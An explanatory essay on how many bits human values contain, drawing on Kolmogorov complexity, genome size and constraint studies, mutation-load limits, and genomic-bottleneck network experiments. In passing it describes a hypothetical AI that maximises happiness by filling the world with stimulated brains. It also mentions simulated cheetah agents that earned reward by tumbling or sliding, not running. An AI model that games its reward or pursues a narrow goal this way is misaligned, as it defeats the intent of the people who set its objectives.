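# Genome, Development and Culture as Bounds on the Information in Human Values

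## What is being counted: values, their sources and bits

The information content of human values is the number of bits needed to specify what people care about. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Philosophers and biologists have long disputed how much of human motivation comes from nature and how much from upbringing. Framing the question in bits is more recent, and comes largely from people who study artificial intelligence (AI) safety. A machine meant to act on human values has to get them from somewhere, and its builders want to know whether specifying those values would take a page or a library.

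### The argument from the genome

A genome is the complete text of an organism's DNA, and biologists can count its letters. Nobody can count the influences in a childhood. That is much of the appeal of an argument that starts from the genome:

1. What humans inherit passes through the genome.
2. The genome holds at most N bits.
3. Only a fraction of those bits concerns motives; the rest goes to livers, skin, bone and the upkeep of cells.
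4. So human values contain few bits.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives an explicit version of the first two steps. Suppose someone has the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed a farming people, some basic biochemistry, a few facts about the Earth's climate, and unlimited computing power. That person could simulate whole human societies and study the simulated people until their values were known to any precision. The starting data total about ten gigabytes, so the values cannot need more than about that. The essay suggests that the bound may even be ten or a hundred times too high, because much of the DNA probably does very little. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* supports the third premise. It infers that genes hard-code only relatively simple machinery, such as the layout of the brain's learning systems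 and their settings.

The first premise is true of biological inheritance. But children also inherit a language, a cuisine and often a religion, none of which is encoded in DNA. The LessWrong essay exempts history and social context from its bound, but the fourth line does not. Whether that line follows depends on what counts as a value and what it means for a value to contain bits.

### The claim at stake

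If the conclusion were true, it would seem to undercut a well-known reason for pessimism about AI. In *Complexity of value*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky considers what it would take to write an AI that does the right thing "without further looking at humans", so that its preferences must be complete when its programmers finish. He argues that those preferences would have to contain a large amount of data, and that any simple goal proposed in their place is almost certainly wrong.

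Yudkowsky contrasts this with factual reasoning, which has a small core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Natural selection gave humans enough of that core to find fruit trees and avoid snakes, and the same core later let them discover general relativity. He thinks goodness has no such core, so an AI that behaves well on a varied set of moral problems may still fail on the next one.

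He illustrates this with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good name. These values are hard to reduce to one another. A little more freedom may make people happier, but an agent that cared only about happiness, and had the power to act on it, would fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness and leave freedom out.

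The thesis includes the claims that values comprise many independent facts and that no short rule generates those facts. It also includes fragility, the idea that a small error in the specification destroys most of the worth of the result. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Yudkowsky's example is a definition of a good life that is correct except that it does not require anyone conscious to live it.

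Yudkowsky's illustrations involve a specification of a thousand bytes, or a list that will not fit into a page of computer code. A ceiling of some gigabytes is millions of times higher than a thousand bytes. So the genome argument could succeed in full and complexity of value could still be true, unless the third premise makes N very much smaller. "Few" in the conclusion may mean few compared with the wiring of a brain, which could still be too many for a programmer to write down without a mistake.

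### Three things called values

A man who has not eaten since morning may be hungry, want his grandmother's pork dumplings, and think, on reflection, that he ought to stop eating meat. In ordinary speech, all three states belong to his values, or to what he cares about, but they have very different origins.

Hunger and distress at isolation are innate drives, motives whose circuitry genes build without any learning. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes how AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a mostly hard-wired "steering subsystem", which supplies goals, priorities and reward signals, and a "learning subsystem", which acquires its content from experience during the animal's life.

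The wish for those particular dumplings is learned, and no gene specifies them. An adult has very many such desires, for people, places, careers, teams and tunes, and most are for things that did not exist when the human genome took its present form.

The thought about meat is a considered moral judgement, and it can overrule the desire. A society can also hold considered judgements, in its laws and settled norms, but this requires an account of how many people's judgements combine into one. Considered judgements could take more or less information to specify than desires. Jeremy Bentham hoped to reduce all human value to pleasure, and a person who came to agree with him on reflection would discard most of the detail in their desires. Yudkowsky expects such reductions to fail, but he grants that settling the question requires first choosing an account of what makes a judgement correct. One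 candidate is reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has adjusted their principles and particular judgements until the two agree.

The genome argument applies most directly to the drives. Complexity of value concerns what an AI ought to aim at, which is much closer to the considered judgements. Both could be right, since the value generators (the drives and the brain's learning rules) might take few bits to describe even if the values they produce from a lifetime's experience take many.

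### Four ways to count

The word "information" needs the same care, because at least four quantities go by that name.

The simplest measure of information is storage capacity. As Dynomight explains in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, an object that can take any of 2ⁿ patterns stores n bits, whichever pattern it holds. A row of ten light switches has 1,024 settings and therefore a capacity of ten bits, even if all the switches have been off for years.

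Shannon information, named after the engineer Claude Shannon, is the number of bits needed to pick out one case from a known distribution. A case with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so rare cases carry more. Dynomight imagines a friend who communicates only by sending pictures of three pet rabbits. Fluffles comes up half the time, and Marmalade and Sparklepuff a quarter of the time each. Once both people have copies of the pictures, the friend can send 0 for Fluffles, 10 for Marmalade and 11 for Sparklepuff. Fluffles then carries one bit and each of the others two, for an average of 1.5 bits per message. Shannon called this average the entropy.

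Each picture, however, takes up a megabyte, and someone who has never seen the rabbits would need all of it. That megabyte is closer to the picture's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a row of ten thousand 1s, which has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A row of ten thousand coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

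Yudkowsky has Kolmogorov complexity in mind. Its value depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. An exact number of bits therefore means little unless the language is specified. No program can compute the complexity of an arbitrary object. Finding a short description proves an upper bound, but there is no general way to show that nothing shorter exists. The genome argument likewise gives only an upper bound.

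Those who think values are incompressible need a different argument, and Yudkowsky's is that there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Grünwald and Vitányi show that fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Most thousand-byte strings therefore barely compress. The mathematics is sound for strings chosen at random, but human values came from evolution and upbringing, and the genome argument claims to have found a short process that writes a long text. Incompressibility is a reasonable starting expectation, but evidence about the origins of values could overturn it.

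The definition also ignores running time. Yudkowsky accepts that some tiny program might pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared. He sets this program aside because it would need an absurd amount of computing and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent races along the way. His thesis concerns descriptions that a real project could use.

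Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives, on average, about another. Suppose a stranger comes from one of four equally likely villages. People in two of the villages speak one language, and people in the other two speak another. Identifying the village takes two bits. Hearing the stranger talk narrows the choice to two villages, which leaves one bit, so language and village have one bit of mutual information. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known.

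A factor that does not vary carries no mutual information. If everyone had identical genes, for example, genes would carry no mutual information about who wants what, even though nobody would want anything without them.

Kolmogorov saw that the measures suit different subjects. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote his remark that the probabilistic definition works well for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is unclear how to apply it to a novel. Differences among human societies are somewhat like the telegrams, since there are many societies and one can ask how often each custom occurs. The values all humans share are more like the novel, since nobody has a catalogue of other intelligent species from which to estimate how probable those values were.

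### A hundred norms

Suppose there are 100 norms, each of which a society either has or lacks. All societies are the same on 90 of them and differ on the other 10. How much information do one society's norms contain?

An outsider who knows nothing about humans needs up to 100 bits, one for each answer. Someone who already knows the 90 shared answers and which 10 norms vary needs at most 10. If nine societies in ten say yes to each varying norm, independently of the others, the average falls to about 4.7 bits. If two of the norms always go together, the second adds no bits.

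Describing the pattern takes 90 bits for the 90 shared answers and about 44 more to specify which 10 of the 100 norms vary, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them. The total of 134 bits is more than the 100 needed to describe a single society directly. With two societies, however, using the pattern makes the full description shorter (154 bits against 200), and with ten it is much shorter (234 against 1,000).

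Grünwald and Vitányi give a general theorem that the average Kolmogorov complexity of the outcomes exceeds their entropy by at most the complexity of the distribution, plus a constant. Here the distribution is the human pattern. A person who quotes 10 bits and a person who quotes 100 disagree about whether the listener already has that pattern, not about any society.

The smaller number also leaves out the norms that matter most. If every society forbids parents to kill their children for fun, that norm adds nothing to the 10 bits, even though it is among the first things one would want to teach a powerful machine. Dynomight makes the same complaint about DNA. One person's genome compresses to about 4.6 billion bits with the best known method, and to fewer than 120 million given a reference human genome, but the DNA that all people share is often what an organism most needs.

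### Who is listening

Value information is the number of bits needed to specify what a person or people care about, given stated background knowledge. That number depends heavily on what the background knowledge includes. A commenter on *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, another LessWrong essay, considers the finding that a language model may represent goodness along a single direction in its internal activity. The commenter replies that the same model probably has a single direction for "elephant", and nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The number can pick out the concept only because the rest of the model already contains it.

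Mathematicians write this dependence as K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Every estimate of the information in human values depends on some y, which authors do not always state. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* is fairly explicit about its y. It first bounds the values by the genome for a reader with unlimited computing power, then considers an AI only mildly more capable than a person, which would need the content spelled out in usable form.

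The essay's low estimate, about 10⁸ bytes, is a guess at how much a competent parent has learned about raising children, or a zookeeper about keeping one species alive. The high estimate, about 10¹² bytes, allows for a hundred thick, illustrated textbooks on each of a hundred subjects. It is around a hundred times larger than the genomes the essay began with, which is consistent because textbooks contain explicitly what the simulator would have had to discover.

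Even the low figure assumes a reader who already has relevant knowledge. Parents are already human, and the essay compensates for its AI not being human by giving it a language model that can imitate people's reactions, without counting that model towards the total. A commenter on the essay would go further and count only the extra information needed by a listener who already has a snapshot of the Internet. That number is much lower, and the commenter thinks it is more relevant.

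## How much information the human genome holds

The genome argument depends on N, the number of bits in the genome. DNA is a chain of paired chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds (A, T, C and G). Each base determines its partner, so a pair has only four possibilities and holds 2 bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so a first estimate of N is about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes (MB) at eight million bits per megabyte.

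Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent. Dynomight puts their combined capacity at 12.12 billion bits for a woman and 11.94 billion for a man, because the Y chromosome is shorter than the X. Either figure is about 1.5 gigabytes, the size of 40 minutes of standard-definition video. But the two copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information to the first.

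The best programs shorten a single copy of the genome by only about 25%, even though repeated sequences make up 50 to 60% of it. Dynomight guesses that the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed size, and so arrives at the 4.6 billion bits mentioned earlier, or 575 MB, for both copies.

Programs that store a person's genome as differences from a reference genome need under 15 MB, because any two people share about 99.6% of their DNA. But a genome-based bound on the information in human values must also include the shared DNA.

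Neither kind of program distinguishes the letters that affect the body from those that don't. A stretch of DNA that has no effect, and that millions of years of mutation have scrambled, hardly compresses at all, so almost all of it counts as information.

### Constrained DNA

Only about 1% of human DNA codes for protein. Some of the rest controls when and where genes are active, some holds chromosomes together, and much has no known use. The ENCODE project, which mapped biochemical activity in the genome, labeled about 80% of it functional. Critics reply that biochemical activity doesn't prove function, because a cell may copy a stretch of DNA into RNA and then discard the RNA.

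A stricter test is whether the DNA has been preserved over evolution. Carriers of a harmful mutation leave fewer descendants, so stretches of DNA where mutations do harm change less over time than chance predicts. Biologists call these stretches constrained.

In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) lined up pairs of mammal genomes and measured the distances between neighboring mutations that insert or delete DNA letters. If these mutations were harmless everywhere, the distances would follow a predictable curve. Real genomes have more long stretches without these mutations than the curve predicts, and the excess indicates how much of the genome natural selection protects.

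Humans and mice share only 69 million constrained bases. More closely related species share more, because DNA outside the protein-coding genes gains and loses functions fairly quickly. Rands and colleagues extrapolated to an evolutionary distance of zero and estimated that 253 million bases of human DNA are constrained today, with a 95% confidence interval of 220 to 286 million.

Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, compared the genomes of 240 species for the Zoonomia project. They used the remains of mobile DNA that inserted itself into ancestral genomes, and now appears to do nothing, to estimate how much change to expect. At least 332 million human bases, or 10.7% of the genome, have changed less than that. At 2 bits each, these bases hold 83 MB.

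| What counts | Share of genome | Bases | Capacity at 2 bits per base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained in both humans and mice (Rands and colleagues) | 2.2% | 69 million | 17 MB |
| Constrained in humans today (Rands and colleagues) | 8.2% | 253 million | 63 MB |
| Constrained across mammals, at least (Christmas and colleagues) | 10.7% | 332 million | 83 MB |
| Biochemically active (ENCODE) | about 80% | about 2.5 billion | about 620 MB |

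The Zoonomia percentage varies between publications. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, gives 11.6% for the same 332 million bases because he divides by the 2.85 billion that the project analyzed. A companion preprint, *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, cites about 13%.

A more recent estimate comes from genetic differences among living people. Selection keeps harmful variants rare, so an excess of rare variants shows where it is acting now. In the preprint *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) conclude that mutations in about 7 to 9% of the noncoding genome are harmful. The agreement with estimates from comparing species is somewhat reassuring, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

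Comparisons between species may overcount constrained DNA, because some DNA may look constrained only because it mutates slowly. In *Strong correlations between mutation rates and selective constraint in the human genome?*, Barroso and Ragsdale (2026) find lower predicted mutation rates in noncoding DNA that biologists identified by its conservation. The difference may be real, or it may come from how researchers estimate mutation rates.

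### From bases to bits

Constraint can miss functional DNA, because a function that arose recently has had little time to leave a trace. Di and colleagues find that the 5% of noncoding sites most conserved across mammals contain fewer than 20% of the harmful noncoding mutations in humans. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports signs of selection in living people on regulatory DNA conserved only among primates. If some human motives evolved recently, a comparison of 240 mammals could easily miss the DNA behind them.

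Some DNA also matters for its presence or length, regardless of the order of its letters. Graur (2016), in *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution*, calls this "indifferent" DNA, and calls DNA whose order matters "literal". *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a study of roundworms, suggests a possible example of indifferent DNA in the spacer between a gene's starting point and a distant switch that controls it. Changing one letter in the spacer might do nothing, while removing a hundred might stop the switch from working.

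Failing to count such DNA hardly changes the total, however, because choosing a spacer's length from a thousand possibilities takes only about 10 bits. A thousand letters of DNA could hold 2,000 bits if every letter mattered.

There is also an error in the other direction, because a constrained base carries the full 2 bits only if exactly one of the four letters works. If two letters work equally well, it carries 1 bit, and if three do, about 0.4. Protein-coding genes often allow such substitutions. They specify proteins in three-letter units called codons, and the cell translates the 64 possible codons into only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. A codon therefore specifies at most about 4.4 bits of protein sequence instead of 6.

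Some letters in coding DNA can change without altering the amino acid. In the Zoonomia data, Christmas and colleagues found significant constraint at 74.1% of the coding positions where any change alters the amino acid, but at only 18.5% of those where no change does.

*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) uses 0.4 as the probability that a mutation at a functional site is harmful, which allows a rough correction. If a base is equally likely to mutate to each of the other three letters, the average functional site tolerates 2.8 of the four and carries slightly more than half a bit. At that rate, the 332 million constrained bases would hold a little over 20 MB. These bases are probably less tolerant of mutation than the average functional site, so this estimate may be too low.

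### The shortest DNA that still makes a person

Dynomight proposes a measure that would handle all of these complications, the "phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity" of your DNA. It is the shortest compressed length among all versions of your DNA that, in a one-cell embryo, would still produce someone who looks like you and has the same capabilities. Useless stretches and the choice between interchangeable letters add nothing to this length, and a spacer adds only the bits needed to state its own length.

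Nobody can calculate this number, because nobody knows which changes would be harmless. Dynomight guesses that the DNA could shrink by at least 75% but no more than 98%, which gives 60 to 750 MB.

That sum mistakenly counts the 2 bits per base twice, because its starting figure of 12 billion bits, the capacity of both copies of the genome, already includes that factor. Without the second multiplication, 2% of the genome is 240 million bits (30 MB) and 25% is 3 billion bits (375 MB). Applying the same percentages to a single copy would roughly halve both figures.

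### A ceiling from natural selection

Another approach is to estimate how much meaningful DNA natural selection could maintain. Copying errors damage useful DNA in every generation. If selection removes these errors more slowly than they occur, the information decays, so the mutation rate might limit how much meaningful DNA a genome can hold.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate the cap for mammals:

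1. Each harmful mutation costs, on average, one death or failure to reproduce. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it kills anyone, so mild mutations cost as many deaths as severe ones.
2. If two parents have 16 children and two of them survive to breed, selection has picked one in eight, which is 3 bits. For mammals, a realistic figure is about 1 bit per generation, shared across the whole gene pool.
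3. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10⁸ per generation.
4. One bit of selection can therefore protect about 10⁸ meaningful bases. At 2 bits each, they hold 25 MB.

Yudkowsky then wrote a small program to check the argument. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. The results did not match the calculation. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of sustainable information scaled as the inverse square of the mutation rate.

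In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky explains the mistake. Removing one mutation may require one death, but one death can remove many mutations. Suppose individuals carry N harmful mutations on average. Random mating distributes these unevenly, so the number per individual typically varies by about √N. If the half of the population with the most mutations leaves no children, the average falls by roughly √N.

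A genome with G meaningful bases and an error rate of u per base acquires uG new mutations each generation. Gains and losses balance when uG ≈ √N, where N is the number of faulty bases. If a species can survive with a fixed fraction of its bases faulty, N is proportional to G, and the largest sustainable G is proportional to 1/u². With u at 10⁻⁸, 1/u² is 10¹⁶, millions of times the size of the human genome. Even if only one base in a thousand can be faulty, the limit is still far above the size of the human genome.

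This calculation is idealized too. It assumes that selection always eliminates the individuals with the most harmful mutations, but animals with few harmful mutations also die by accident. The simulation removes one reason to believe in a 25 MB cap, but it is not evidence that the genome holds more. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25 MB calculation and advised readers to instead cite older biological arguments and the small number of human genes, about 25,000.

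The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already raised a different objection in the comments on the original post. He imagined a program in which much of the code appears at random or follows mechanically from earlier code, and the programmer can choose at most K bits. Nearly all of the finished code might still do something. In the same way, selection might have chosen few bits in a genome where many bases have a function.

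Yudkowsky agreed that a duplicated gene can acquire a new function more easily than its number of letters would suggest. But he replied that every base that matters is exposed to copying errors in each generation, however it got there. His reply is fair, because Aaronson's objection counts against a limit on how fast evolution gains information, while the 25 MB figure depended on a limit on how much it can keep. The simulation undermined that second limit.

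Biologists had studied both limits for decades. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that the lineage leading to higher mammals had gained about 10⁸ bits (roughly 12 MB) since the Cambrian period. R. P. Worden argued in *A Speed Limit For Evolution* (1995) that a whole species gains on the order of one bit per generation.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derive a more general upper limit on the rate at which the genome can gain information, equal to the population size multiplied by the cost of selection. They also find that maintaining a bit has a much lower cost of selection when it is spread over many weakly selected sites than when it is stored by fixing a single letter.

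Estimates of the maximum share of functional DNA are just as sensitive to assumptions. *The Case for Junk DNA* starts from 70 to 150 new mutations per person. If a population can withstand only about one harmful mutation per person per generation, at most 1% of the genome can depend on its exact sequence. If it can withstand as many as ten, as later models suggest, the limit is about 10%. At 2 bits per base, these limits are equivalent to 8 MB and 78 MB.

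Galeota-Sprung and colleagues think that mutation is unlikely to impose a low limit on how much of the genome can be functional. They compare the average person with the fittest person likely to be born. Earlier work by Graur had used an ideal person with no harmful mutations, who will never exist. If 10% of the genome is functional and a harmful mutation inherited from both parents reduces fitness by 1%, the ideal person would have to be about 24 times as fit as the average, which seems absurd. The fittest person likely to be born in a population of a billion would be only 1.88 times as fit as the average.

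If the entire genome were functional, that ratio would still be only 7.4, and it would fall back to 1.88 if each mutation reduced fitness by 0.1%. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues make no claim about how much of the genome is functional. Their result means evidence for a small functional fraction has to come from studies of constraint, such as Zoonomia, not from a general limit on selection.

### Inheritance outside the genome

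So far, N has stood for DNA alone. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil relied on the same premise in 2010 when he estimated how much information the design of a brain contains. He began with about 800 MB of DNA, assumed that compression would reduce it to about 50 MB, and assigned half of that to the brain. He equated the brain's 25 MB with a million lines of code.

The match with Yudkowsky's figure is a coincidence, since Kurzweil did not derive his from mutation rates. His compression step is far too optimistic if taken literally, because real compression programs shrink a single copy of the genome by only a quarter. The 50 MB figure is more reasonable as an estimate of the DNA that matters. Kurzweil separately assumes that half of it is for the brain, and the genome's small size is little evidence for or against that.

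The biologist P. Z. Myers replied on his blog that the genome does not contain the brain's design. He argued that DNA supplies molecular tools and rules for using them, and that the brain develops as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. In his view, nobody could derive a brain from the sequence without understanding all those interactions. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive a brain from DNA, and had used the genome only to estimate how much information the design required.

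Part of this dispute is about computational difficulty rather than information. Predicting how a protein folds may take enormous computation, but if the sequence and the laws of chemistry determine the shape, specifying it takes no additional bits. Myers's stronger point is that a genome describes a brain only when there is a living cell to interpret it. In the notation K(x|y), y must include that cell, and every figure in megabytes leaves it out.

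How much could the cell add? Some parts are easy to bound:

- **The genetic code.** A table that assigns each of 64 codons to an amino acid or a stop signal takes about 280 bits.
- **DNA outside the nucleus.** Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA. Its 16,569 base pairs hold about 4 kilobytes.
- **Chemical marks on DNA.** One copy of the genome has about 28 million sites where a common mark, a methyl group, may or may not be present. At one bit per site, the marks could hold 3.5 MB, although the early embryo erases and rewrites most of them.

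Estimating the information in the egg's other contents requires guesswork. If development depends on the starting amounts of products from 20,000 genes, each specified to one part in a thousand, recording those amounts would take about 25 kilobytes. Recording the weekly amounts of 100 substances that the womb supplies over 40 weeks, at the same precision, would take about 5 kilobytes.

These tolerances are invented, and the list omits the physical arrangement of the egg. A description of every molecule's position would be far longer than the genome, but most of it would be unnecessary, because healthy embryos develop from eggs that differ in almost all of those details. No one knows how much of it a reader who knew chemistry but had never encountered a cell would need. Describing the cell's proteins would add little, because the genome already encodes them.

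Even a large addition would matter for human motives only if it were specific to humans. Mice and chimpanzees use the same genetic code in the cell nucleus as humans, and their ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) are very similar to ours. In 2007 a team in Seoul reported that it had cloned two gray wolves by putting nuclei from wolf cells into dog eggs and implanting the embryos in dogs. The clones were wolves, but wolves and dogs are close relatives and the experiment did not test the animals' motives. Similar transfers between distantly related species usually fail early in development, so eggs contain something that has to match the genome.

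Hormones in the womb are a better candidate for inherited information about motives, since exposure to testosterone before or soon after birth changes later sexual and aggressive behavior in many mammals. But a hormone level is a single quantity that a few bits can specify. Its effect depends on which cells have receptors for the hormone and how those cells respond, and the DNA contains most of the instructions for both.

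## How a small genome builds a brain with drives

Even the whole genome is far too small to list the connections in a human brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that listing the connections in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, while the genome can hold about 10⁹. Neuroscientists call this roughly million-fold mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

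The figure of 10¹⁵ is easy to reconstruct. The cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, so identifying one takes about 33 bits. If each neuron connects to 10,000 others, specifying every connection takes a little over 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 400 terabytes. Shuvaev and colleagues arrive at 260 terabytes with a similar calculation.

A small animal's genome can be large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and their wiring is much the same in every worm. A table recording whether each neuron connects to each of the others would have about 91,000 yes-or-no entries. The worm's genome can hold 200 million bits, enough to store that table about 2,000 times.

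Simple rules and chance can account for some of the wiring that the genome is too small to list, so experience need not supply all the missing bits. The figure of 10¹⁵ bits is the length of a list of connections, and a long list can have low Kolmogorov complexity. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbors" fully specifies the wiring of a grid of any size. A growing nerve fiber may also settle at random on one of several equally good partners, which adds bits to the list that come from neither genes nor experience and may not affect behavior. The genome therefore has to work by rules, but we cannot infer from its small size alone how much of the brain's organization people learn.

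### Wiring by rule

Embryos use several kinds of rules to build the brain. A nerve fiber can recognize its target by the molecules on the target's surface, so a gene that puts the same molecule on a million cells can direct a million fibers. Many brain regions repeat a small circuit, and one set of instructions builds every copy. In the visual cortex, neurons that respond to edges at similar angles can sort themselves into groups, because simple rules strengthen or weaken their connections according to use.

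These are good ways to make a retina or a sheet of cortex, where the same pattern repeats. They don't obviously explain how a spider builds a web, or why rats innately fear the smell of foxes. Both behaviors need particular connections in particular places. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore tested whether a short set of rules could wire an artificial neural network for a specific task before any training.

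An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what it does. In the experiment a large network stood in for the brain and a much smaller one for the genome:

1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Give every unit in the large network a label, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Train the small network to take the labels of any two units and predict the weight of the connection between them.
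3. Run the small network on every pair of units, and replace the large network's weights with its predictions.
4. Train the large network a little more from this new starting point, then repeat the cycle hundreds of times.

The small network never stores the weights. It is a rule for calculating any one of them from a pair of labels.

The first task was to recognize handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 parameters (its weights and a few other adjustable numbers). The small networks that generated them, one for each set of parameters, had 1,973 parameters in total, a 322-fold compression. A large network built from this "genome" correctly identified 94% of new digits before any training of its own. A fully trained network identifies about 98%, and guessing gets 10%. With a genome of 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, accuracy before training was 79%.

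Shuffling the generated weights brought the starting score down to 10%. This shows that the genome had specified which connections should be strong, rather than merely supplying weights of about the right size.

On CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs in ten categories such as cats and airplanes, a network compressed 92-fold classified 76% of images correctly before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played its first games nearly as well as a trained network.

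Compression also changed the solutions that training found. A simulated cheetah earns reward for moving forward, and ordinary training often produced networks that made it tumble or slide along on its back. Networks generated from a genome only 4.9-fold smaller made it run normally. They also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. A smaller genome seems to leave less room for tricks that work only in one setting.

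Yet the information that passes through the bottleneck can be specific to one task. When Shuvaev and colleagues took the network generated for digits and trained it to recognize clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. Transfer from CIFAR-10 photographs to house numbers worked much better, and the generated network learned as fast as one that started from the full set of trained weights, with 92 times fewer numbers carried over. The benefit came from the early layers, which process simple features of an image. Carrying over only the last two layers slowed learning. So a small genome can encode visual processing that helps with many tasks, but it can also encode something so specific to one task that it slows learning on another.

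### From a thousandfold to a millionfold

A 322-fold compression is far less than the millionfold compression the human cortex requires, but the ratio should improve with size. Each label for N units needs about log₂ N binary digits, so doubling the number of units adds one digit to each label while roughly quadrupling the number of possible connections.

*Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that is closer to biology. The model arranges units on a grid and gives each simulated gene a center of activity from which its influence fades with distance. A unit's position determines which genes are active in it, and a table of gene pairs determines how strongly any two units connect. The length of this description depends on the number of genes and layers, so adding units doesn't make it longer. The model recognized more than 80%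 of digits with a 4,000-fold compression.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the idea to memory tasks. Their large network was a chain of identical modules, and a small network generated the connections from each module to the next. As the tasks became harder and the chain grew, the number of parameters to train stayed nearly constant, whereas it grew with every module when the researchers trained the connections directly.

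These results make it plausible that a short genome could specify complicated innate abilities. They are weaker evidence about how real genomes do it, because the models leave out most of biology:

- **Evolution.** In Shuvaev and colleagues' method, each round of learning directly rewrites the genome. Animals do not pass on what they learn in this way. Evolution has to find useful changes through mutation and selection.
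- **Development.** The small network receives a ready-made label for every unit and calculates the weights exactly. An embryo has to grow the neurons, give them their chemical labels and move them into place, with chance affecting every step.
- **The starting design.** The researchers chose the number of layers and the learning method in advance. The compression ratios do not count the information in those choices, which a real genome would have to supply, or in the program that reads the genome.

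These networks also differ from humans in how their goals were set. The video game supplied the score, and the researchers decided to reward the cheetah for moving forward. An animal has no outside source of scores, so its genome must build circuits that treat some outcomes as better than others.

### Steering and learning

Byrnes proposes where those circuits are by dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume to the learning subsystem. It includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions. Genes lay out its architecture and learning rules, but in Byrnes's account its connection strengths start out random and its first outputs are useless. The steering subsystem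 makes up the remaining 10% or less, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and works without having to learn its job first.

Byrnes compares the contents of the steering subsystem to what programmers call business logic, the parts of a program that deal with particular real-world requirements. Tax software, for example, might have a rule that returns from California need an extra form. A programmer couldn't deduce this rule from general principles, so somebody has to write it in. An animal likewise needs a rule that cold causes goosebumps, and another that a lack of food causes hunger, makes eating more rewarding and reduces fertility.

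Some of these rules produce behavior directly. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird of prey, and makes them flee. Other rules send rewards and error signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes suggests that these signals let broadly similar learning machinery serve very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, and a human's might reward gaining status. He calls the example oversimplified, and it doesn't explain how the steering subsystem could reward status without access to learned concepts such as a job title or a debt.

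The chemistry of the hypothalamus suggests how a genome could encode such rules cheaply. When a rat has eaten, its brain releases a messenger called α-MSH. Certain neurons that produce oxytocin, which promotes social and sexual behavior in rats, have receptors for α-MSH and respond by releasing oxytocin. A well-fed rat therefore becomes more interested in company. The link between the two drives depends on one kind of neuron making one kind of receptor. If the gene for the receptor already existed, evolution may have needed only a small change in where it was active. (In humans, eating releases a related hormone, vasopressin, instead.)

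Stimulation experiments support part of Byrnes's account. Activating small, specific groups of cells in the steering regions of rodents can produce thirst, itch or nausea, and doctors stimulating the human hypothalamus and midbrain have set off shame and despair. So these regions can trigger such states, but they may not contain everything the states involve. Shame, for example, also depends on knowing what other people think of you, and that knowledge is presumably in the cortex.

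Byrnes also points to people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, who can explain what fairness requires without feeling moved by it. He infers that social drives are separate from general intelligence. The example suggests that a person can understand a norm without caring about it, but some of his evidence comes from people he knows personally, and it doesn't show where in the brain the difference lies.

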